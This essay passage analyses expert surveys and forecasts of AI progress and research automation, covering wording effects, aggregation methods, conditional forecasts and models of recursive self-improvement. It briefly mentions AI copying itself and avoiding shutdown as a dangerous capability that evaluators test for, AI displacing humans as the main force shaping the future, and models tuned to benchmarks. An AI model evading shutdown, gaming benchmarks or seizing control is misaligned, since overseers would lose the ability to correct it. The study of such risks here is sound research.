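LEAP's results don't settle the matter either. The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The experts therefore didn't simply give each option a third. But they could have started from equal shares and adjusted too little, or favored the middle option because it looked typical. Bouchard pointed out that you can't tell how much a question's wording matters from only one version of it.

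A second version could test this by showing half of the panel a fourth option in which AI barely improves. Under the "best match" rule, panellists should already have put such futures under slow progress, so the new option should take votes only from the slow scenario. If the predicted shares for moderate and rapid progress also fell, the list of options would be influencing the answers.

### When a predicted vote becomes a probability

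LEAP panellists predicted votes for the scenarios, not how likely each one was. But the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard noticed the difference, and the blogger titotal explained it in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

A panellist who predicts the vote has to consider both what AI will do and how the panel will judge it. If only two outcomes are possible, rapid progress or something slower, the expected share is

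share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*,

where *p* is the probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and *b* is the share that would choose it anyway if progress were slower.

Someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress and expects *a* to be 90% and *b* to be 20% should predict that 36% of the panel will choose it. The numbers come from a similar example by titotal. In reverse, a predicted share of 23% with the same *a* and *b* implies only a 4% chance of rapid progress. If *a* is 70% and *b* is 10%, the same predicted share implies a 22% chance. The published 23% is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about AI.

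This assumes that panellists worked out the expected share, but many probably didn't, even though it is the best strategy under the squared-error rule the institute uses to score these answers. The question is three and a half pages long, mostly because of the scenarios, and doesn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later said that he had misunderstood it. If some panellists gave the probability of rapid progress and others predicted the vote, neither the probability nor the predicted vote can be calculated from their average.

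Asking about votes lets the institute score the forecasts and reward accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count how many panellists say it was. Ezra Karger of the institute told titotal that the format is also useful for stubborn panellists. Someone who will say progress was rapid no matter what happens can still sensibly forecast what others will say.

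However, titotal thinks that one question can't separate a panellist's view of AI from their view of the panel. The proposed solution is to ask panellists directly how likely each scenario is, and to add questions about the panel that the institute can score. This would make the survey somewhat longer, but it would give the panellists' own probability for each scenario, which most readers thought the survey already reported.

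In November 2025 the author who had replied to Bouchard agreed that the report should use the phrase "best matching" when describing the scenarios. By 2 December the institute had also rewritten the passages to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, and had made the same change in its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report, which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. That seems fair for a report with 18 questions, but this question was one of the few about AI progress in general and the one readers were most likely to quote.

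### The same scenarios in another survey

The institute also used the three scenarios in a survey about the economy from October 2025 to February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for 2030. On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Superforecasters expected slower progress, giving 45.0% to slow and 12.6% to rapid.

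The AI specialists' answers varied widely, with the middle half of those for slow progress running from 16.5% to 60%. If the three options had largely determined the answers, they should have been much closer together. A smaller pull on everyone would leave this spread intact, so the result rules out only a very strong effect.

LEAP panellists considered the scenarios again in February 2026 and expected faster progress. Their median expert gave the rapid scenario 20%, compared with 10% in the economic survey. Economists made up a much larger share of the experts in the economic survey, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the median economist also gave 20% in LEAP and 10% in the economic survey. Karger and colleagues suggest that differences in the samples and the timing could both have contributed. We can learn little about framing from this comparison, since both surveys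 used the same kind of scenarios.

Participants in the economic survey also used the scenarios as conditions for their forecasts. They forecast economic growth assuming that rapid AI progress had happened by 2030, whether or not they believed it would. This helps with a short horizon because people who expect advanced AI at very different dates can discuss the same imagined world. The median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario, compared with 2.5% without any condition. For the AI specialists, the figures were 5.3% and 3.0%.

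Karger and colleagues used these answers to work out why economists disagree about long-run outcomes. They found that the disagreement came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would progress. This contradicts an earlier analysis by the economist Tom Cunningham, who thought forecasters mostly disagree about the AI itself.

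A reason to be careful with this result is that the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Participants who forecast the economy of 2050 had to imagine the next twenty years of AI progress themselves. One economist wrote that AI would be about equally capable in all three scenarios by 2050. Another might expect the rapid scenario's early lead to grow much larger. Their forecasts would differ because they disagree about AI after 2030, but the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics. Under the rapid scenario, the gap between the economists' and AI specialists' medians grows from 0.4 percentage points in the late 2020s to 1.8 in the late 2040s, but either kind of disagreement could explain that growth.

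### The closest experimental evidence

The largest effect comes from the lightning-odds experiment described earlier, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. According to Bouchard, people's median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" after seeing the odds of rare events.

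The institute changed both the format and the examples at once, so the test can't show how much each contributed. Either change could plausibly lower the estimate. People who think in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer, and reading about lightning puts very small numbers in their minds.

The LEAP author who replied to Bouchard called this a problem with measuring very low probabilities, not an effect of the question's wording. Most forecasts of research automation give probabilities high enough that this problem doesn't matter, but a researcher who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 may round it up to 1%, which is a hundred times higher. Tiny probabilities are more common over short horizons, so answers to a five-year question could overstate the average chance even if naming five years doesn't influence anyone.

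ESPAI comes closer to testing the effect of horizons because it randomly asks respondents for either dates or probabilities. Only the probability group sees set periods, and its answers imply later dates for HLMI. Respondents may take the longest period, 40 years, as a hint that HLMI is far off, but the difference between giving dates and giving probabilities could by itself explain the gap.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned researchers to a five-year or a longer horizon and then asked when AI will automate research, so the size and direction of any effect are unmeasured. Naming five years could make answers too early if respondents start from that figure and adjust too little, or too late if they reject it as absurdly soon and overreact. The LEAP report's author said in November 2025 that the panel's surveys include tests of framing and that the institute would publish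 more about them, which may provide better evidence.

### An experiment that would measure it

The experiment would need one precisely defined milestone, such as an agent that can implement, run and report an experiment from a written description. A survey team would randomly divide AI researchers into three groups. The first would say whether this will be possible within five years or later, the second would answer the same question for 25 years, and the third would skip this step. All three groups would then estimate how many years it will take for the chance that this is possible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

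The anchoring index is the difference between the medians of the five-year and 25-year groups, divided by the 20 years between the two horizons. If the five-year group gives earlier dates than the group without a horizon, the horizon pulls answers towards itself, and if it gives later dates, researchers are reacting against the horizon. "Never" can count as a very large number of years, since a few extreme answers don't affect a median.

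How many people the experiment needs depends on how large the effect is. Forecasts of this kind vary by large factors, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. Suppose that the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, which means that about two thirds of the answers lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs roughly

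*n* = 16 / *d*²

people, where *d* is the difference between the logarithms of the two medians. For medians of 9 and 17 years, as in the example above, that is about 40 people per group, and LEAP's panel of 339 experts would be more than large enough. For medians of 12 and 14 years, which give an index of 0.1, it is about 670 per group. Three groups of that size would need more people than the 1,580 whose answers AI Impacts kept in its latest round.

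Interviewers usually mention the five-year period only in passing, which is a weaker intervention than asking people to compare their forecast with it. A fourth group could therefore read only an introduction saying that the survey is about the next five years. If its answers matched those of the group without a horizon, interviewers could keep using the phrase without worrying that it changes what people believe.

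At the end, every respondent could also give the probability that the milestone will arrive within five years. The team could then compare the median dates of everyone who said about 10%, which would show how often real researchers differ as much as Ana and Ben do.

The team should also repeat the experiment with a more distant milestone, such as a research loop without people. Researchers use coding agents every day and have some basis for judging how quickly the agents improve. Nobody has seen a research loop without people, so a number in the question may influence their answers more. Forecasts also differ most for that milestone.

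## How can the disagreement be measured?

An experiment that varied the horizon in the question would show how far that number moves the typical answer. Whether the shift is large depends on how much researchers who see the same wording differ. If two wordings give dates eight years apart, that gap is large when people who saw the same wording agree to within five years, but small when they differ by fifty.

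Analysts have several ways to measure how much people differ, and these can give quite different impressions of the same survey.

### From three answers to a curve

Before averaging the ESPAI forecasts, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two of the points but usually misses the third.

Tom Adamczewski looked at these misses when he reanalysed the 2023 round for AI Impacts in December 2024. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This happens because the fit minimises the sum of (*p* − *q*)², where *p* is the respondent's probability and *q* is the curve's. By that measure, moving someone from 90% to nearly 100% is no worse than moving them from 50% to 60%, although it turns odds of nine to one into odds of thousands to one. Adamczewski prefers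 the log loss,

−Σ [*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)],

which grows without limit if *q* approaches 100% while *p* stays at 90%. He also tried curves flexible enough to pass through all three points. The original fits were very poor for more than 15% of the answers he examined, but none of his changes to the fitting moved the combined curve much.

A bigger assumption concerns the years after the last answer. In 2023 the median fixed-years answers for full automation of labour (FAOL) were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Someone who gave exactly those answers has said nothing about when the chance reaches 50%. Three common families of curves can all pass through the 2% and the 10%, and come within one percentage point of the 0%, but they give very different dates:

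| Family of curves | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Weibull | about 140 |
| Gamma | about 160 |
| Lognormal | about 230 |

The choice of curve matters much less for people with short timelines. If a researcher gives chances of 20%, 60% and 95% for 10, 20 and 50 years, her 50% date lies between 10 and 20 years whichever curve the analyst picks. But at least 15% of the fixed-years group gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years. Their three zeros don't determine a date, because a curve centred on 2150 fits them about as well as one centred on 3000.

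The combined curve is steadier than these examples suggest, partly because the other half of the respondents name their 50% date directly. But its far end is still mostly extrapolation. With the original method, the chance of FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843, about 770 years after the last year that the fixed-years group considered.

### Splitting the spread between three experts

Once each expert has a curve, an analyst can separate disagreement between experts from the uncertainty within each one's forecast. Suppose three experts forecast when AI will be able to do a researcher's full job. Their mean waits are 4, 12 and 35 years, with standard deviations of 2, 6 and 15 years. The average wait is 17 years, so

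variance between experts = [(4 − 17)² + (12 − 17)² + (35 − 17)²] / 3 ≈ 173

average variance within experts = (2² + 6² + 15²) / 3 ≈ 88.

Disagreement accounts for two thirds of the total of 261, compared with an average of about half in LEAP's early waves.

Most of both figures comes from the expert with the longest timeline. Without that expert, the variance between the other two is 16 and the average variance within their forecasts is 20, so disagreement falls to 44% of the total. Using the logarithms of the waits makes the result depend less on one person, because the step from 4 to 12 years then counts about as much as the step from 12 to 35. If the experts' curves are lognormal, disagreement makes up about 80% of the variance on the log scale.

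Neither version can handle an expert who thinks the milestone may never come, since that expert's mean wait is infinite. The analyst can instead pick a year and use each expert's probability *p* that the milestone will have arrived by then. If *m* is the average of those probabilities,

*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*.

An expert who says "never" has a *p* of zero. With lognormal curves, the three experts' chances for year ten are about 99%, 44% and almost zero, and disagreement again accounts for about two thirds of the total.

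### What the usual summaries leave out

Surveyors often report the median of the experts' own median dates, which is about 11 years for these three. The averaged curve also crosses 50% after about 11 years. A third option is to take the middle expert's probability for each year and join these points into a median curve. The two curves agree at 50% but look very different elsewhere:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
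|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged curve | 4 years | 11 years | 30 years |
| Median curve | 7 years | 11 years | 16 years |

The averaged curve is wider because it includes both the disagreement among experts and each expert's own uncertainty. The median curve here is the middle expert's forecast, so it doesn't show that one expert expects automation in four years and another in 35. The interquartile range of the experts' median dates shows that disagreement but leaves out how unsure each expert is.

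A median alone doesn't measure either kind of spread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, the median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median could be 62% whether every expert said about 60% or just under half of them said 5%.

Readers can also mistake a confidence band for the range of opinion. The band around ESPAI's combined curve shows how precisely the survey estimates the average, and it narrows as more people respond. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample and that respondents' predictions had not converged. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

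Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. In the fixed-probabilities format, 15% of respondents thought the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 50% within seven years, and another 15% thought this would take at least 50 years. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI's timing, only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much".

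### Adamczewski's version of the 2023 results

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the same answers gives noticeably different results. The table shows when the chance of full automation reaches 20%, 50% and 80% under each method.

| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged curve | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaged curve | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

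(The published FAOL date is 2116. His calculation with the original method gives 2110.)

The last row reaches 80% earlier than HLMI does alone, even though it includes the much later FAOL answers, because the median curve isn't affected by how extreme the latest answers are. An averaged curve can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents give the milestone almost no chance. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone he compared, including the occupation of AI researcher, with the median curve starting below the averaged curve and later overtaking it.

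He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly for convenience. The median gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. Averaging the years does not work. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, because AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years, and fewer than one "never" in 100 answers is enough to produce that mean.

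Another candidate is the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme probabilities more weight. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% only lowers it to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This larger drop makes sense if a forecaster who says 0.1% really has ten times stronger evidence against the event than one who says 1%. But the method doesn't work with forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, and ESPAI has many of both. Adamczewski could have replaced these with values such as 1% and 99%, but the choice of replacement changes the result so much that he rejected the method for a headline figure.

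No single curve shows how polarised the FAOL answers are. In the forecasts for 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents is near 0% and another is near 100%, so a combined probability of 50% matches hardly anyone's view. The HLMI answers don't split this way.

Adamczewski pools HLMI and FAOL because he thinks the two questions should in principle get the same answer, and because readers will remember only one date. Of the articles he checked, seven cited at least one of the dates, and six of those cited only the HLMI date. He gives the two questions equal weight in a single curve to stop people from choosing whichever date suits them.

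The pooled date of 2073 doesn't answer either question, and it makes the experts look more divided than they are, since part of the pooled spread comes from the wording. Adamczewski accepts these drawbacks but points out that ESPAI's published dates already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a lot. Anyone who objects to pooling on principle would have to report four separate dates. He is moderately confident in this choice, which seems about right. The pooled date is of little use for forecasting research automation, because respondents were asked about AI researchers directly.

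Adamczewski's preference for a range is easier to defend. Where space is short, he would write that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. A single year implies a precision that nobody claims, while the range shows that the typical respondent is unsure by decades. But the range only marks where one curve rises from a 20% chance to an 80% chance, so it shows uncertainty, not disagreement between respondents. To show disagreement, he adds the middle half of the answers for each of the two years. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and a quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%.

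### Is a wording effect large?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the effect of framing within one definition of AGI at 10 to 15 years. To judge whether that is a lot, one can divide the difference between the two wordings by the standard deviation among people who saw the same wording. The result is called Cohen's *d*. When the two groups are the same size, the wording accounts for a share of

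*d*² / (*d*² + 4)

of the total variance.

For example, the average answers to the two versions of the extinction question were 3.2 percentage points apart, and Grace and colleagues report standard deviations of 23 and 26 points within the two groups. The difference is about 0.13 standard deviations, so the wording explains less than half a percent of the variance. The difference is statistically detectable because almost 2,000 people answered, but knowing which version someone saw would hardly help you predict their answer.

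Dates first need to be converted to the logarithm of the wait in years, because a few very late answers would otherwise dominate the standard deviation. For HLMI, the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of the years to a 50% chance were 7, 20 and 50, which is close to a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In a bell curve, those outer percentiles are 2.07 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is (ln 50 − ln 7) / 2.07, or about 0.95. The fixed-years format doubled the combined wait from 17 to 34 years, so *d* is ln 2 / 0.95, or about 0.7.

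For FAOL, the corresponding answers were 20, 70 and 200 years. The gap between the medians of 20 and 70 years is the combined effect of everything that differs between the HLMI and FAOL questions.

Answers about retail salespeople show the effect of question format most directly. In the fixed-probabilities group, only about 15% of respondents put the 50% date later than 2043. In the fixed-years group, the median probability for 2043 was exactly 50%, so a 50% date of 2043 was near the late end of the first group's answers but in the middle of the second's. This difference corresponds to a *d* of about 1.

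| What changed between the versions | Effect in standard deviations (*d*) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Extra example in the question on AI safety research | 0.03 | under 0.1% |
| Extinction from AI advances or from loss of control | 0.13 | 0.4% |
| Probabilities or dates, for HLMI | about 0.7 | about 12% |
| Probabilities or dates, for retail salesperson | about 1.0 | about 20% |
| Every task or every occupation | about 1.2 | about 27% |

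The last three rows are rough, since they assume that answers in both groups follow bell curves of about equal spread. The HLMI row also compares combined curves with individual answers. Even so, most of the variance in every row is between people who saw the same version. Some of that variance comes from noise or misread questions, but a researcher's view of AI probably affects her answer more than the wording does.

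For a survey's headline date, however, the question format matters more than differences between individuals. Those differences largely cancel out when about 850 people answer each version, so chance would rarely change the typical HLMI wait by more than about 10%. Changing the format doubles the wait. A policymaker should therefore look first at the questions when two large surveys give different dates, and at the experts' beliefs when two named experts disagree.

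### Missing experts and round numbers

All of these measures describe only the people who answered. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents in 2023 and found that people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.

Citation counts had no significant effect on the HLMI forecasts, so the missing senior researchers may not matter much. The missing industry staff could matter more, because Field and colleagues found a divide between frontier companies and universities. Suppose that 30% of non-respondents work in industry, which would mean about 18% of respondents do. Suppose also that industry staff expect automation ten years sooner than academics. The average wait is then only 1.2 years longer among respondents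 than among non-respondents. If *w* is the share of industry staff, the variance caused by the gap is *w*(1 − *w*) × 10², which is 21 for non-respondents but only 15 for respondents. In this example, non-response has little effect on the average but hides more than a quarter of the variance caused by the gap.

Using the median does not protect against nonresponse bias. Only 15% of those invited took part, so the median for everyone invited could in principle be anywhere, because the other 85% might all fall on one side of the answers given. Skipped questions are a much smaller problem. Even if the roughly 10% who skipped the AI researcher question all held the same extreme view, the true median would still lie between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the answers given.

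Rounding, by contrast, has little effect on averages but sometimes a large effect on medians. If people round probabilities to the nearest five points, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is tiny compared with the ordinary 23-point spread in answers about extinction. But a median usually lands on a number that many people wrote. It can stay at 5% while opinion shifts, then jump to 10% when a few more respondents answer 10% or more. This is why the two extinction medians differ by a factor of two while the averages differ by only a fifth. The ends of an interquartile range can jump in the same way.

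Answers of exactly 0% or 100% may also be rounded. More than a quarter of the fixed-years group gave a 100% chance that a retail salesperson's job will be automatable by 2073. Some of them may have meant 99%. Rounding 99% up to 100% hardly changes an averaged curve, but it makes the geometric mean of odds impossible to calculate.

For dates, rounding matters most when the wait is short. Someone who expects HLMI in 47 years and writes 50 changes her answer by 6%. Someone who expects it in seven years and writes five or ten changes hers by about 30% or 40%, which on the logarithmic scale is more than a third of the ordinary spread between respondents. Rounding could therefore make two researchers who both expect HLMI in seven years appear to disagree, with one answering five and the other ten.

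## Why do experts disagree even when they answer the same question?

Two researchers who answer the same question in the same format can still give dates decades apart. They may expect different things of AI over the next few years, or they may expect much the same things but disagree about what would follow. Their dates alone don't show which is the case, but their answers to a second question that begins with "if" sometimes do.

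### Asking again with an "if"

A conditional forecast is a probability given assuming that some other event has happened. Suppose an interviewer asks Carla and Dev how likely it is that AI progress will become three times as fast by 2030. Carla says 50% and Dev says 10%. The interviewer then names an event that everyone could observe by the end of 2027, such as an AI agent that beats human researchers at month-long projects. Carla and Dev each say how likely this event is, and how likely the speedup would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

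| | Chance of the event | Speedup if it happens | Speedup if it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Dev | 10% | 55% | 5% | 10% |

The last column follows from the others. If *q* is the chance of the event, and *a* and *b* are the forecasts with and without it, the overall forecast is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Carla and Dev start 40 points apart. The gap shrinks to 15 points if the agent arrives and to 25 if it doesn't. Whether the agent arrives is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would bring two disagreeing forecasters closer together. If Dev had forecast 10% in both cases, the agent's arrival would have widened the gap to 60 points, because only Carla's forecast would have changed.

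Each expects the other's forecast to move closer to their own. Carla thinks there is a 50% chance of the agent, so she expects Dev's forecast to rise to 30% on average. Dev thinks the agent is unlikely and expects Carla's forecast to fall to 34%.

This works only because they disagree about how likely the agent is. If both gave it the same chance, and Carla's forecast stayed above Dev's either way, then if the gap narrowed after one result, it would widen after the other, and it would still average 40 points.

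### A pilot on research automation

In August 2025 METR reported on a pilot survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute to find out which test results would change people's minds. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

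The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. Growth in effective compute between two models is how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match the newer model using the older one's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much to get the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

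| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More than 50% | Some much more sceptical |

RE-Bench changed hardly anyone's views because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. One of them pointed out that the benchmark has a small, fixed set of tasks, so a model could learn to do well on them without getting better at research in general.

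When forecasters supposed that AI could complete month-long projects, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians fell from 12 points to 2.5. METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement, but almost all of the movement came from the superforecasters. The typical expert either expected AI to manage such projects anyway or didn't think that this would be much evidence about speed. The experts rose above 50% only when they supposed there was agreement that AI could replace researchers altogether.

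METR's conclusion also applies only if AI succeeds. Suppose both groups gave success a 25% chance, and treat each median as one person's forecast. If AI then failed, the superforecasters' forecast would drop to about 5%, the experts' would stay near 20%, and the gap would grow to about 15 points.

The groups disagreed far more about how a speedup would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling in one year. The median superforecaster gave each event a probability below 0.5%, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but this didn't close the gap. The experts generally thought threefold acceleration implied AGI, while the superforecasters were split on that and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

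With so few participants, replacing one or two could have changed these medians noticeably. The experts were also an unusual group, chosen for experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. METR saw signs that some participants understood the terms differently despite the careful definitions, so even here they may not all have answered the same question.

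### Eight weeks of argument

The pilot's participants gave their forecasts without a long debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an earlier Forecasting Research Institute project, run in April and May 2023, that is a rare test of whether informed people converge when they have plenty of time to argue. The project asked whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100, so its probabilities can't be used to estimate when AI will automate research.

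The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about this risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

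The two groups barely converged. The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. That drop was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

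The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the pair of participants the institute used as typical, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by only about 5%. Several cruxes together might narrow it more, but their effects can't just be added up because the institute didn't ask how the cruxes were related.

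Much of the remaining disagreement was about the longer run. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450 (both medians). Their estimates of the chance of a severe bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

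The institute traced part of the disagreement to general views of the world. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Benchmark results in 2030 will not settle which starting point is better.

The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. More usefully, it shows that two people can agree that very capable AI is coming and still make forecasts four centuries apart about what it leads to. The METR pilot found a smaller version of the same pattern.

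### Does faster coding speed up research?

Some of the disagreement about research automation is about how fast AI will progress. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

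Which path a forecaster expects depends a lot on the dispute mentioned earlier, over whether researchers' time or computing power limits research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explores both possibilities in a series of economic models. It cites an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that never reached a public product. That makes a shortage of computing power plausible, but it doesn't show how much one would slow research. Better researchers, human or AI, might learn the same from fewer or smaller experiments. An earlier study tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, but its results were inconclusive.

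People can be the bottleneck too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have built tools to monitor the agents in response, so this limit may loosen. For now, the limit supports Owen's pessimists, who thought a capable agent would save less time than people imagine.

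The difference between what individuals report and what their company achieves also contributes to disagreement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, while employees estimated that AI let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the employees' figure very weak evidence. It also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

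### Do the gains compound?

Even if AI speeds up research, the speedup might happen once or it might feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Working against it is the tendency for new ideas to become harder to find. They call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps getting faster with no additional people or computing power. In their model this requires

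return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research, for example, is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. If the product of these terms is below 1, progress slows unless the company keeps adding people or processors. Automating research completely doesn't guarantee a product above 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the AI improves.

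Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of their own speedup that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but self-sustaining acceleration would require about four times.

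They call the calculation tentative and say the 9% seems to have been rising. The threshold is also uncertain. They list two estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computing power needed for a model of given ability, one by a factor of 3.5 a year and the other by a factor of 10. As compound growth rates, these differ by a factor of about 1.8. If the true return to research were 1.8 times the value in their calculation and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and 9% would be enough. Published estimates can therefore support both an optimist and a sceptic.

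A year of fast progress wouldn't necessarily settle the disagreement. Suppose the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and while it lasts it could look like the start of an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a number modelled on the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is above 1 when each round of improvement leads to a larger one. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

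The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical about both speed and consequences. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he notes that some people interpret the doubling at Anthropic as a one-time jump, or as a sign that the company has tuned its models to the benchmarks. He argues that the gains, even if real, are mostly in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and he sees little improvement in most other jobs. He also says that total pay for programmers hasn't noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. This isn't decisive, because AI that does programmers' work for them could hold their pay down.

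Hanson's larger question is whether intelligence consists of a few general abilities or many separate ones. If there are many, an AI that is very good at coding won't quickly learn law or plumbing. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the economy. In their model, narrow abilities can accelerate without broad ones. Hanson could therefore be right about the economy even if AI takes over most AI research within a few years. His argument counts more against an early date for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task.

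### Anthropic's staff and the American public

If people learn something about the next few years by working inside a lab, their answers should differ from those of outsiders. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and, through the polling company Morning Consult, to 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* adds the average shares of work.

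| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers' own work |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | More than half | 5% of workers |
| Say AI cuts a task it suits to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

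Only Anthropic's staff gave an answer close to research automation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, their median estimate was that AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. If people did the other 5% of the hours at their old speed, development could become at most 20 times as fast.

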